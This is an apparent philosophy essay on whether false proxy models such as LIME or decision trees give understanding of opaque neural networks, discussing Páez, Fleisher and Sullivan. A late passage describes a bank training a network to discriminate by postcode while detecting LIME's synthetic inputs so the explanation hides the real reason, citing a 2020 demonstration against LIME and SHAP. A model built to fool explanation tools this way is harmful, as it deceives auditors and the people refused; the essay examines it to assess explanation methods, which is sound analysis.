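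The full equation is false too, because it ignores air resistance and the cable's weight and assumes that the cable never stretches. The engineer can use it to check the linear model because it is more accurate about how gravity pulls at different angles, which is the part she simplified. To check whether the cable's weight matters, she would need another theory that includes it, or careful measurements.

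### The collapsed bridge

Páez gives a similar example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a bridge collapse. Páez thinks the example shows that someone can understand why something happened through an account that is not strictly true.

Suppose an engineer using Newton's theory concludes that a lorry's weight broke a corroded bolt, and that a sound bolt would have held. For a lorry travelling at 30 metres per second, relativity changes Newton's figures by a few parts in a thousand million million, while the strength of steel can easily vary by a few per cent. Her conclusion can therefore be true even though the theory is false. A defender of non-factive understanding might reply that her explanation still includes the false claim that gravity exerted a force on the lorry, since gravity isn't a force in general relativity. But she only needs to say that the bridge had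 to push up on the lorry with a certain force to support it, which is true in both theories.

The example seems to meet the parity condition of Doyle and colleagues, since an engineer who somehow did the whole analysis with general relativity would understand the collapse no better. But the engineer in the example has true beliefs about the bridge that she reached through a false theory, and Lawler's view allows for that.

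Suppose instead that gusts of wind made the deck twist a little further each time, until it tore apart. An engineer who treated the wind as a steady push might still blame the corroded bolt, which in fact broke only because of the twisting. Newton's physics would be as accurate as before, but she would not understand why the bridge fell, because her model left out the gusts, which made the difference to whether it fell.

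Páez's second example is an economist who successfully explains a sudden rise in inflation with a model that cannot be literally true. This example is harder to assess because nobody has a more accurate theory of the economy to check the model against, as physicists can check Newton's physics against relativity. Without one, nobody can calculate how far wrong the model is or show that the factors it omits are unimportant. If we grant that the explanation succeeds, we seem to have already assumed that the economist has found the real cause.

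### Understanding as successful use

The bridge engineer's understanding shows in abilities such as designing a bridge that won't fall down in the same way. Páez suggests in *Axe the X in XAI* that being able to fix, improve, profit from or game a system can all be signs of understanding it. Several philosophers go further and say that understanding consists in abilities like these.

One of them is de Regt (2015), who treats understanding as a skill rather than as knowledge. In his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that science aims at correct explanations, that scientists have to build models of phenomena to explain them, and that they can build these models only with theories they find intelligible. A theory is intelligible to scientists if its qualities, such as simplicity or being easy to visualise, help them build models with it. One test is whether they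 can see the theory's characteristic consequences without doing the full calculation. The crane engineer passes this test if she can see at once, without putting numbers into the formula, that a longer cable means a slower swing.

Intelligibility in this sense depends on the scientists as well as the theory. De Regt points out that in the seventeenth century most people thought only a mechanics of bodies pushing on one another was intelligible. In the eighteenth century, after Newton's success, action at a distance became the model of an intelligible theory. De Regt still requires theories to fit the observations and be consistent, though not to be true.

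Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), also treat understanding as an ability, but they still require truth. On their inferential account, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she can make correct what-if inferences about it. She understands more if she can make more of these inferences or make them more precisely, and inferences about theoretically or practically important aspects matter most. They judge understanding by how well she makes these inferences rather than by how well she feels she understands, because psychologists have found that people often overestimate how deeply they understand things.

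They call their account factive because incorrect inferences don't count, though the model can still contain falsehoods. In their view, the dependence that an explanation cites, such as the dependence of the crane's period on the length of its cable, has to match the world closely enough. They also distinguish two reasons for putting falsehoods into a model. Galilean idealisations remove disturbing influences so that one factor's effect stands out, as when the engineer ignores air resistance. Tractability assumptions just make the mathematics solvable, as when she replaces sin θ with θ.

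A conclusion that depends on a tractability assumption may reflect only the mathematics. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski therefore recommend robustness analysis, in which modellers check whether the conclusion still follows from different tractability assumptions. The engineer could replace sin θ with the more accurate θ − θ³/6, or solve the full equation on a computer. Either way, the period would still increase with the square root of the cable's length, but wide and narrow swings would no longer take the same time, so she should not believe that they do for the real load.

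The main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling put two kinds of agent on a checkerboard and let any agent who was unhappy with its neighbours move to an empty square. Even if agents object only when their own kind makes up a small minority of their neighbourhood, for instance less than a third, a few moves can make other agents unhappy, and agents keep moving until the board is highly segregated. Later researchers found the same result with many neighbourhood sizes and preferences, although some changes, such as a different type of preference or more random errors, can prevent it.

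The model ignores differences in wealth, discrimination by estate agents and much else known to segregate cities. Here robustness analysis can only partly replace the full equation that was available for the crane. If a result survives many changes to the model, we have reason to think that it doesn't depend on one particular false assumption, but we still don't know how much of Chicago's segregation came about in this way. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski make a related distinction between understanding a model and understanding something with it. A sociologist can become very good at predicting what will happen on the checkerboard without getting any better at answering questions about Chicago, and may easily mistake one skill for the other.

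Their account needs to restrict which what-if inferences count. The crane engineer can correctly infer that if the period were longer, the cable would have to be longer too. But if she makes the period longer by letting the load swing more widely, the cable stays the same length. James Woodward, whose theory of explanation Kuorikoski and Ylikoski draw on, uses the pendulum to make this point. In his view, we explain something by inferring what would happen if someone intervened to change one of the factors. The engineer's inference from period to length is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't explain the cable's length.

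Páez doubts that an account based on what-if inferences can be factive. Many claims about what would have happened are impossible to verify, he says, and we accept them only because they follow from a theory that we can never confirm completely. His argument is a good reason to be modest about how much we understand, but it doesn't show that understanding is possible without truth, because a claim can be true even if nobody can verify it. Engineers can also test many of their what-if claims, for example by changing the cable.

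In *Models as Epistemic Tools in Engineering Sciences* (2009), Boon and Knuuttila treat a model as a tool that people build and reason with to create or improve a device or a material. Knuuttila (2020), in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, adds that modellers build a model as a system of dependencies designed to answer a particular question. The linear pendulum model of the crane fits this account. It isn't a bad model for being no use in predicting when the cable will snap, because it wasn't designed to answer that question.

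Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine is an example of such a tool. It has no friction and wastes no heat, so nobody could build one, but engineers know that no real engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. As with the pendulum, they know the direction of the model's error. If the hot side is at 500 degrees above absolute zero and the cold side at 300, the limit is 1 − 300/500, or 40 per cent. An engineer whose engine reaches 35 per cent knows that she can improve it only a little unless she makes the hot side hotter or the cold side colder.

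### Success with the wrong mechanism

If understanding means successful use, people may understand a system while being quite wrong about how it works. An ancient astronomer could use Ptolemy's theory to predict where Mars would appear in the sky, including when it would seem to stop and go backwards for a while. According to the theory, Mars moves round a small circle whose centre moves round the earth on a larger one. In reality, Mars seems to go backwards because the earth is overtaking it.

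Páez reports a version of this objection that concerns explanation. If explanations didn't have to be true, we would have to accept that Ptolemy's theory explained the motions of the planets, and that the caloric theory, which treats heat as a fluid, explained the behaviour of hot bodies. Páez keeps truth as a condition on explanation and argues that people can understand things without explanations. But the same problem then arises for understanding, since it is no easier to believe that an astronomer using Ptolemy's theory understood why Mars appeared to move backwards.

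De Regt can say that the Ptolemaic astronomer understood the planets by the standards of his time. The astronomer certainly had a skill, and it would be unfair to hold him to standards that nobody had thought of. But de Regt's view makes it hard to describe what later astronomers discovered. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays on the near side of the sun, so people on earth should never see its whole face lit up. In 1610 Galileo began observing Venus through a telescope and found that it has a full set of phases, like the moon. It seems natural to say that earlier astronomers had misunderstood Venus all along. On de Regt's view, it is easier to say that their theory stopped giving understanding when the new observations came in, though nothing about Venus had changed.

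Kuorikoski and Ylikoski have a better reply, which distinguishes models that explain a phenomenon from models that only capture its observable regularities and may be useful for little besides prediction. The astronomer could predict where Mars would be next spring, but he would have been wrong about how its backward motion would change if the earth took two years to go round the sun. He could make few correct what-if inferences about the planets, so on their account he understood little about them. This seems right, but it answers the objection by making understanding require correct beliefs about what depends on what. Successful prediction is then evidence of understanding, and weak evidence if all the predictions are of one kind.

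A model that is wrong about a mechanism can give engineers right answers to some questions and badly wrong answers to others, as Carnot's 1824 analysis of heat engines shows. Carnot relied on the caloric theory and thought that heat drives an engine as falling water drives a mill, without being used up. He was right that the greatest possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures of the engine's hot and cold ends. But an engineer who used his picture to design the cooling system would expect all the heat that entered the engine to come out at the cold end. In an engine that is 40 per cent efficient, only 60 per cent of it does.

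Another reply is that the astronomer had a different kind of understanding. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, separates explanatory and objectual understanding from pragmatic understanding, which he thinks consists of skills that a person has worked to acquire. A doctor who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays has pragmatic understanding, even if she can't describe her method, but good eyesight alone doesn't count. A crane operator who can stop a load swinging by feel would presumably have it too. On this view, we can credit the astronomer with a real achievement in using Ptolemy's theory and still deny that he understood the planets. But anyone who gives this reply has to accept that skill with a model isn't by itself objectual understanding of its target.

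Sailors who navigate by the stars still calculate as if the stars were fixed to a huge sphere turning round the earth. Their model is much like part of Ptolemy's and works for the same reasons, but a modern navigator need not be mistaken. She knows that the earth turns rather than the stars, and she knows from modern astronomy which questions she can safely use the sphere to answer. Ptolemy had no better theory to check his own against, so he could not have known which parts of it to believe.

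## The argument that approximate models give understanding of a network

The crane engineer could rely on a false model because she had a better theory to check it against. Páez, by contrast, thinks nobody can give a true explanation of what an opaque neural network does, so he recommends that people who want to understand one use a false proxy model.

### From proxies to objectual understanding

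In his 2019 paper, Páez reasons roughly as follows:

1. An explanation must be true, both in what it explains and in the facts it gives as the reason.
2. To give a true explanation, people need access to a thing's inner workings or to the complete set of factors that produced it. An opaque network blocks this access.
3. Understanding is less strict. People can understand something through a model that isn't literally true, and without having an explanation.
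4. A proxy model displays parts and shows how they are related.
5. Objectual understanding consists of grasping how the parts of something are related. So a proxy can give a person objectual understanding of a network.
6. Understanding one decision is objectual understanding on a small scale, as Grimm holds, so it requires some understanding of the network that made the decision.

He concludes that proxies are the best way to understand an opaque network, and that nobody can understand its individual decisions without them.

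Páez borrows an example from Peter Lipton to show that people can understand things without explanations. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, turn may come to understand why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards, even if she couldn't put the reason into words. Páez also gives the example of a subway map, which must have the right number of lines, stations and intersections to be useful, even if its distances are wrong.

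These examples make it plausible that a false or wordless model can give understanding. But the orrery and the map are both accurate about structure. The orrery has a ball for each planet, in the right order around a ball for the sun, and the map shows which stations are connected. So the examples support Páez's conclusion about proxies only if proxies are also accurate about the structure of a network.

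### Whether the obstacle is access or complexity

One of Páez's two reasons for thinking that opaque networks block access is that chance plays a role in training. But Páez accepts in *Axe the X in XAI* that a trained model doesn't behave randomly.

His other reason is that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths through its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. In one sense this is wrong. A computer can save every activation while a network processes a picture and repeat the run with any one of them changed, so a researcher could follow any single path. But there are too many paths to follow them all. If a network has three hidden layers of a thousand units each, and every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, a billion paths lead from each input to each output.

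In the later paper, Páez adds an argument based on identifiability, a term from statistics. Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well. For example, if two hidden units swap places and take their connections with them, the outputs don't change. Páez infers that nobody can verify which of these equivalent networks produced a given output, so nobody can give a true account of how it did so. This would be a good argument about people who see only inputs and outputs, such as the customers of a company that keeps its network secret. But the company has the file of weights that its computer is using, so it doesn't have to work them out from the training data.

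Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are explainable because an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes. For example, Carl Hempel thought that scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. If they replace one law with a thousand narrower laws that together entail it, the deduction is much longer but still valid. To explain why a network gave a picture a certain label, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight in the network and every pixel value in the picture, then deduce the label from them. They make similar claims about three other philosophical accounts of explanation, one statistical and two causal.

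Páez replies that a list of weights contains no laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and the weights are particular facts about one network. Páez also denies that the causal accounts apply, because the units pass numbers to one another and numbers aren't physical causes. On a fifth account, the unificationist one, scientists explain things by giving a unified account of many different phenomena. Prasetya (2022) argues that networks can't be explained in this way either.

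These objections may well show that networks don't fit particular theories of explanation, but they don't show that any fact about a network is impossible to discover. Páez himself suggests that networks would better suit Woodward's theory, which is based on what would happen if things were different. They do suit it, because a researcher can change an activation, run the network again and see what happens. The change takes place in a real computer, so it is literally a cause.

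So the obstacle is the network's complexity, at least for anyone who has the weights. Páez could instead argue only that nobody can follow a complete explanation of a large network. That would still give people a reason to use proxies, but it would leave open two possibilities that his original argument seemed to rule out.

An incomplete explanation can still be true. A fire investigator can correctly blame a damaged wire without listing everything else the fire depended on. Suppose a dermatologist photographed a mole with a ruler beside it, and a network labelled the picture "melanoma" but stopped doing so when someone edited the ruler out. We could then truthfully say the network gave this label partly because of the ruler, without knowing much else about the network.

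Researchers can also check a proxy against the network itself. In this respect, a researcher with the weights is more like the crane engineer than like the economist in Páez's inflation example, who has no complete record of the economy to check a model against.

### Functional and mechanistic understanding

Páez thinks that only some summaries of a network's behaviour give understanding. He uses a distinction that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld draw between two ways of understanding an event. Functional understanding relies on functions, goals and purposes, while mechanistic understanding relies on parts, processes and immediate causes. Someone may understand functionally why an alarm clock beeps at seven because she knows its owner wanted to wake up then. To understand it mechanistically, she would need to know that a circuit had connected the buzzer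 to the power supply. People often favour functional reasoning and seem to find it less demanding.

Páez says LIME and similar techniques give only functional understanding of a network, because they ignore the computation between input and output. He thinks anyone who settles for this is treating the network as an oracle. Patterns that held in past data may not hold in the future. Methods that aim at functional understanding are also more likely to produce explanations that are oversimplified and tailored to users' expectations. And if a decision harms someone, the network's past accuracy doesn't settle who is to blame.

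The meaning of "functional" shifts in this argument between how a network's inputs relate to its outputs and what the network is for. A person could know either of these without knowing much about the other. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use "functional understanding" in a third sense, for insight into how a trained system works as a whole. Páez's complaint is about people who know only how inputs relate to outputs.

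Such people can sometimes deal with his worry about future data. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss networks that researchers had trained to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that show left and right. When researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The markers had been a good guide to illness only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The researchers showed that the networks were using the markers by changing only inputs. To see why this was a problem, they also had to know where the images came from, but they didn't need to know anything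 about the hidden units.

A more serious problem for Páez is that most proxies are functional in the same sense as LIME. To build a decision tree that approximates a network, a programmer typically runs the network on many inputs and fits the tree to the outputs. The tree may cover many more cases than LIME does, but the programmer hasn't looked at the hidden units either.

### A proxy for multiplication

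Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs their product. Someone who uses it mostly on numbers close to 1 wants a proxy that only adds and subtracts. When both inputs are 1 the output is 1, and a small change in either input then changes the output by about the same amount. So, near the point (1, 1),

x₁x₂ ≈ 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) = x₁ + x₂ − 1

If we subtract the proxy from the true product, we get the exact error:

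x₁x₂ − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

| Inputs | Network | Proxy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| (0.9, 1.1) | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| (1, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | 4 |

A user who has the error formula knows as much about this proxy as the crane engineer knew about the linear pendulum. If both inputs are within 0.1 of 1, the error is at most 0.01. The proxy's figure is too low when both inputs are on the same side of 1 and too high when they are on opposite sides. Further from 1, the proxy can even get the direction of an effect wrong. If x₂ is −1, for example, raising x₁ lowers the product but raises the proxy's figure.

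Páez argues that people can't explain networks partly because the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the other inputs. Multiplication also has this feature, yet people understand it. Large networks are hard to understand because they have so many of these interactions.

Now suppose that there are two such networks, which compute the product by different steps. Both have hidden units that square whatever they receive. Network A has two of these units, one for the sum of the inputs and one for the difference:

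x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Network B has three, one for the sum and one for each input on its own:

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂²

For the inputs (1.1, 1.1), network A computes 1.21 − 0 and network B computes 2.42 − 0.605 − 0.605, which is also 1.21. The two networks agree on every other pair of inputs, so they have the same proxy near (1, 1), with the same errors. But if a researcher gives each network the inputs (1, 1) and sets to zero the unit that squares the sum, network A outputs 0 and network B outputs −1. The proxy approximates the function that both networks compute, but not the mechanism of either. No part of it corresponds to that unit, so nobody could have used it to predict either output.

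Páez can still say that the proxy displays parts and relations. The parts are the two inputs and the output, and someone who grasps the proxy understands how they are related near (1, 1). But she understands only how the network behaves, and Páez himself calls this sort of understanding "different and more limited".

Páez might reply that a proxy for a whole network is better than LIME because people can use it to reason about cases they haven't tried. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help them understand the mechanism. The formula x₁x₂ matches the outputs of both networks exactly for every input, and someone who knows it still can't tell whether a network works like A or like B. Páez also says that true counterfactual reasoning depends on knowing how a model works. By that standard, someone who knows only a proxy fitted to outputs can't reason counterfactually about the network any better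 than someone who uses LIME.

Páez could limit his claim to proxies whose parts correspond to parts of the network, as the stations on a subway map correspond to real stations. Our formula for network A is such a proxy, and a person who grasped it would have the understanding that Páez wants. But a researcher has to look at the hidden units to find out whether she has such a proxy, and if she can do that, the network isn't as inaccessible as Páez supposed. She also doesn't need a false proxy to understand one of network A's outputs, because she can follow the steps that led to it.

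### Too complicated or false

Beisbart and Räz present the problem as a dilemma in which explanations of networks seem to be either too complicated or false, and no use in either case. Many networks are so complicated that people can understand them only through idealisations, which are false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and says that a completely correct explanation would just duplicate the network. But it is hard to see how false explanations could help.

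As a way out, Beisbart and Räz suggest that we require truth of explanations but not of understanding. We would then have to accept that nobody can yet explain how deep networks work, and perhaps nobody ever will. But people could still gain "some moderate non-factive understanding" from simplified models. Following Kvanvig, they add that a person who uses such a model knowing where it goes wrong may not have to believe anything false. They acknowledge that philosophers like Khalifa can't take this way out. These philosophers think that understanding something is basically knowing an explanation of it, or coming close, so they have to require truth of both explanation and understanding or of neither.

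This position is close to Páez's but more cautious, since it doesn't imply that true explanations of networks are impossible. By itself, though, it only permits the use of false models and doesn't help people distinguish those that give understanding from those that merely seem to.

The point they take from Kvanvig is more useful, and it may make non-factive understanding unnecessary. Suppose a user of the multiplication proxy believes only that, when both inputs are within 0.1 of 1, the output is within 0.01 of x₁ + x₂ − 1. Her belief is both true and simple. The dilemma seems unavoidable only if an account has to cover everything the network does. Lawler could say that the user has extracted a truth from a false model, and that this truth is the content of her understanding.

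That truth is about the network's behaviour, but there can also be short truths about mechanisms, such as the formula for network A. Whether large networks have mechanisms with such short descriptions is an empirical question that philosophical arguments about factivity can't settle.

### How little objectual understanding may require

Páez's conclusion may also be less impressive than it sounds, because objectual understanding may be very easy to get. This worry comes from a debate about whether scientists can use an opaque network to understand something else, such as a disease.

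Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that approximate models can give understanding. She compares a network to a program that calculates factorials. To find 7!, which is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, one program might keep a running product, and another might work down to 1 before multiplying anything. A scientist whose climate model uses factorials doesn't need to know which method the computer follows. Sullivan thinks we can also learn from Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. It can predict illnesses as different as diabetes and schizophrenia, although one of its designers said of such models that "we don't know how they work". In her view, Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past medical records, but not why a particular patient became ill.

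The comparison with factorials is limited. The climate scientist can ignore how a factorial is computed because she already knows what a factorial is, but nobody has a similarly short rule for which medical records make Deep Patient predict schizophrenia.

Räz and Beisbart have replied to Sullivan by distinguishing kinds of understanding. As Oh and Jin report their view, a scientist has explanatory understanding of something only if she knows the real mechanism behind it. If she knows only how it could happen, she has at most a weaker form, which they treat as objectual. Objectual understanding requires some knowledge of the subject and a grasp of connections within it, but these connections can be merely logical or probabilistic. So a scientist who learned from a network that two symptoms usually occur together would understand the disease a little better, even if she didn't know why they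 did. If this is all that Sullivan means by understanding, her claim is plausible but modest.

Sullivan's defence of opaque models doesn't apply to understanding the models themselves. When we ask how a network works, we are asking about the method by which it computes its outputs, so we can't ignore that method. Sullivan accepts this. But Räz and Beisbart's weak definition does apply, and it makes objectual understanding of a network very easy to achieve. Suppose the dermatologist knows that her network usually labels dark moles with ragged edges "melanoma". She knows something about the network and grasps a probabilistic connection, so by this definition she has some objectual understanding of it. She doesn't need a proxy for that, since she could have noticed the pattern in fifty labelled pictures.

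Whether proxies give objectual understanding of a network therefore depends on the definition. The definitions Páez quotes from Grimm and Greco require a person to grasp how the parts of a system depend on one another. A proxy fitted to a network's outputs doesn't show how the hidden units depend on one another, so it gives at best an understanding of how outputs depend on inputs. If grasping probabilistic connections is enough, Páez's conclusion is true, but it hardly sets proxies apart from other sources of information about the network. He can fairly point out that a good decision tree gives far more understanding than fifty pictures do, but this is understanding of the network's behaviour, and the tree's user could still be completely ignorant of the mechanism.

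Oh and Jin's own argument supports this point. They think scientists can't learn how a phenomenon is structured just from a model that reliably predicts it and an explanation that correctly describes the model, even if both are perfect. Two models could match the phenomenon on every input even though only one works the way the phenomenon does. A scientist with the other model would have equally reliable predictions and an equally correct explanation of her model, but if she assumed that the phenomenon was structured like her model, she would be wrong. A scientist who made the same assumption with the first model would be right only by luck.

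The same reasoning applies when the phenomenon is a network and the model is a proxy for it. Even a proxy that matches the network's outputs perfectly may not compute them the same way.

Researchers can get the missing evidence more easily for a neural network than for a disease. To find out how a disease works, scientists need independent theories or experiments on the disease itself, and those experiments may be slow or unethical. But researchers who have a network's weights can experiment on it as often as they like, and a single intervention was enough to tell network A from network B.

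Oh and Jin also allow that a correct description of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon, provided that scientists have outside evidence to support them. A proxy can suggest hypotheses about a network in the same way. If a decision tree sorts moles by colour and then by their edges, a researcher might search the network for units that respond to colour and check whether changing their activations changes the label. If it does, the tree has helped her understand part of the mechanism, but the experiment is her reason for believing that she understands it.

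### Understandable AI

In his later paper, Páez proposes that researchers replace the term "explainable AI" (XAI) with "understandable AI". Researchers use the word "explanation" for rule lists, decision trees, typical examples and much else, and he doubts that any definition could cover them all. He thinks these methods should share the aim of helping people understand a system, and that people show their understanding by using the system successfully. How much they need to know depends on who they are. A scientist may want a detailed account of what causes what, while a small decision tree may be "causal enough" for someone else.

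Páez also now describes proxies differently. Following Potochnik, he says that a proxy resembles a network in its function and only has to capture the similarities that interest its user. This fits the multiplication example well, but it weakens the contrast he relied on in 2019 between proxies and merely functional methods. He still criticises methods that show users how to change an output without showing them why it changes. The same criticism applies to a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs.

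One of his examples of a proxy doesn't seem to be one. Benjamin Letham and colleagues created a short list of if-then rules that predicted strokes about as well as an opaque model trained on the same data. But they derived the rules from the data, not from the opaque model's outputs, so a doctor who understands how the list predicts strokes may learn nothing about how the opaque model does. The example is better evidence that hospitals can sometimes manage without an opaque model.

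Judging understanding by success lets other people test it, but the result depends on what the person is trying to do. Someone applying for a loan can game a bank's network if she knows which answers on the form will get her accepted, and a good proxy may be all she needs. An engineer who has to fix a network usually needs to know about its mechanism.

Suppose the unit in network A that squares the difference between the inputs breaks and always outputs zero. The network now computes ¼(x₁ + x₂)², so for inputs 3 and 1 it outputs 4 instead of 3. But the best linear proxy near (1, 1) is still x₁ + x₂ − 1. A person who used the proxy to predict outputs in that region would be as successful as before and would not know that the unit was broken.

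## When a false account of a network is an idealisation and when it misleads

Near (1, 1), the linear proxy misleads a user only if she thinks it describes how the network produces its outputs. Some critics think that people who explain opaque networks with simpler models are bound to be misled in similar ways.

Rudin says that a completely correct explanation of a network would duplicate it, so people could use the explanation and do without the network. Any simple model they use to explain a network they still need must therefore disagree with it somewhere, and Rudin concludes that such explanations "must be wrong". Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that Rudin thinks people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin would prefer models simple enough to read, which she thinks are often about as accurate.

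Rudin's argument shows that an explanatory model gets some of the network's outputs wrong, but the output a user asks about may not be one of them. The argument also isn't directly about the steps the network takes.

Mittelstadt and colleagues give a narrower warning, about proxies whose limits users don't know. It doesn't rule out that someone who knows the limits could use the same proxy safely.

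### Fleisher's reply to the rationalisation objection

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher set out what he calls the rationalisation objection, in order to answer it. People sometimes make a decision for one reason and afterwards give another that sounds better. According to the objection, a separate explanatory model does something similar for a network, by supplying a plausible story that may have nothing to do with the real computation. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the result "ersatz understanding". He states the argument like this:

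1. The explanatory model doesn't compute the same function as the network.
2. Its outputs don't match the network's perfectly.
3. A model with both these faults probably doesn't give people much understanding of the network.
4. So explanatory models don't give people much understanding of networks.

In mathematics, two programs compute the same function if they give the same output for every input, so the first premise, taken literally, adds nothing to the second. But Fleisher also describes the first fault as a difference in algorithm, which would make the first premise about mechanistic faithfulness and the second about fidelity.

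Fleisher accepts both premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn a lot from models with both faults. One of his examples is vampire bats, which have to feed every night and can often get regurgitated blood from another bat when they find nothing. Biologists explain how this habit could have evolved by treating it as a repeated game in which each bat does better in the long run if it shares with bats that share. Their model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually and always interact in pairs. None of this is true of real bats, but the model still shows why sharing benefits a bat.

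Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood in a successful model is an idealisation and not just a mistake. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to use. It indicates that a factor is unimportant, for instance by setting the factor's effect to zero when that is obviously unrealistic. And it helps people focus on one causal pattern by leaving out others that are real but distracting.

He then argues that LIME's models have all three. Given a picture that a network has labelled "cat", LIME makes its small changes by greying out different parts. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The user sees only the important parts of the picture, with the rest greyed out. The sum is simple enough to work out with pen and paper. The grey areas flag what made no important difference, and LIME focuses on what mattered near this particular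 picture by making only small changes. Fleisher concludes that a model needs neither perfect fidelity nor an algorithm like the network's to give people adequate understanding of the network.

His best example is a network that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the network relied on the snow in the background, which happened to be more common in the pictures of wolves. The network didn't compute LIME's weighted sum, but the developers didn't have to believe it did. They learned that snow affected the label, which was true, and they could work out that the network would make mistakes with other sets of pictures.

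Fleisher is defending explanatory understanding. In his view, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. The effect of snow on the label is such a pattern, and LIME can detect it without representing any hidden units. So he seems to be right that people can understand why a network gave a particular label through a model that works quite differently. It doesn't follow that they can understand the network's mechanism through such a model.

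### An explanation that hides the reason

Suppose a bank trains a network to refuse loans to people from certain postcodes, and wants to hide this. Real applicants round their incomes to the nearest hundred pounds, while LIME's artificial applications contain incomes like £28,417.62. So the bank also trains the network to ignore the postcode when the income isn't rounded, and instead refuse anyone who earns less than £30,000.

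A woman who earns £28,000 applies for a loan, and the network rejects her because of her postcode. LIME then generates thousands of slightly altered copies of her application, nearly all with unrounded incomes, and fits a model in which only income matters. This model gives the same decision as the network on her application and on almost all the altered copies. But if she finds a better job and reapplies with an income of £35,000, the network will reject her again. It would have approved her first application if she had had a different postcode.

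Sullivan reports that Slack and colleagues demonstrated this kind of deception in 2020 by hiding a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, a similar method that uses game theory to estimate how much each feature contributed.

The explanation of the woman's refusal has all three of Fleisher's signs. It is simple, it sets the effect of her postcode to zero, and it focuses on small changes to her application. But an effect should be set to zero only if it makes little difference, and the postcode decided this case. Physicists can set the interactions in a thin gas to zero because they contribute very little to the pressure.

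Fleisher could reply that his signs are fallible evidence, and that they count as evidence only when the model is otherwise successful. He could add that the bank's explanation fails his own test for understanding, because it gives no information about the causal pattern behind the refusal. That seems right, so the example doesn't refute him. But the example does show that the signs do little to separate good explanations from bad ones. LIME helped in the wolf case because snow did affect the label.

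Fleisher considers how anyone could tell whether an explanatory model is right about a network. He answers that scientists face much the same problem with bats or the climate, which they can understand only through models. They trust a model if it predicts well and has other virtues, and he thinks we should judge explanatory models by the same standards. He admits that many may not yet meet those standards, since different methods often disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision.

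But it is easier to experiment on a network than on the evolution of bats. An auditor can resubmit the woman's application to the bank's network with only the postcode changed. The network will approve it, and the auditor will know that LIME's explanation was wrong.

### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood isn't the problem in itself. But she thinks he has shown only that methods like LIME aim at idealisation, not that they achieve it. She compares the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the assumption.

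Sullivan's SIDEs framework is meant to separate successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. An idealisation fails if it does badly at any of the framework's four stages or if the stages don't fit together.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What purpose does the explanation have in this setting, and what purpose should it have? What do people need to know about the model for that purpose? |
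| Idealisation practice | What methods produce the distortions? Does this way of idealising suit the purpose? What justifies it? |
| Ideals and rules | What norms and values govern the practice? How could researchers turn them into tests? What are the trade-offs between those tests? |
| Explanations for users | Do users understand the explanation's purpose? How can the explanation make clear that it is an idealisation? Do researchers evaluate it by its own purpose or by a different one? |

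LIME's designers wanted to help people decide whether to trust a model. Sullivan points out that trust can mean different things. A patient may trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people won't trust a decision until they understand the reasons for it. If the bank uses LIME to help applicants understand why the network refused them, the applicants need to know which features made a difference to the refusal.

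For the second stage, Sullivan provisionally treats LIME as a minimalist idealisation, an idea she takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A minimalist idealisation may distort only the factors that make no difference to what it explains. This kind of idealisation suits the bank's purpose, and the success of the gas law helps to justify it. But Sullivan is not sure that LIME fits the description, because scientists usually idealise particular cases to show a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts a network's general behaviour to describe a particular case.

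The ideals of this practice are simplicity and finding the factors that make a difference. Sullivan suggests three rules researchers could use to test for them. Let b(x) be the opaque model's output for an input x, and let e(x) be the explanatory model's output for the same input.

- **Map:** ∀x b(x) = e(x). The two models must agree on every input.
- **Elimination:** ∀Y ⊂ I_e, b(X − Y) = b(X). Here X is the full set of input features, and I_e is the set that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features must leave the decision unchanged.
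- **Prob:** ∀x P(rule(x)) > t. One of the other rules must hold with a probability above some threshold t.

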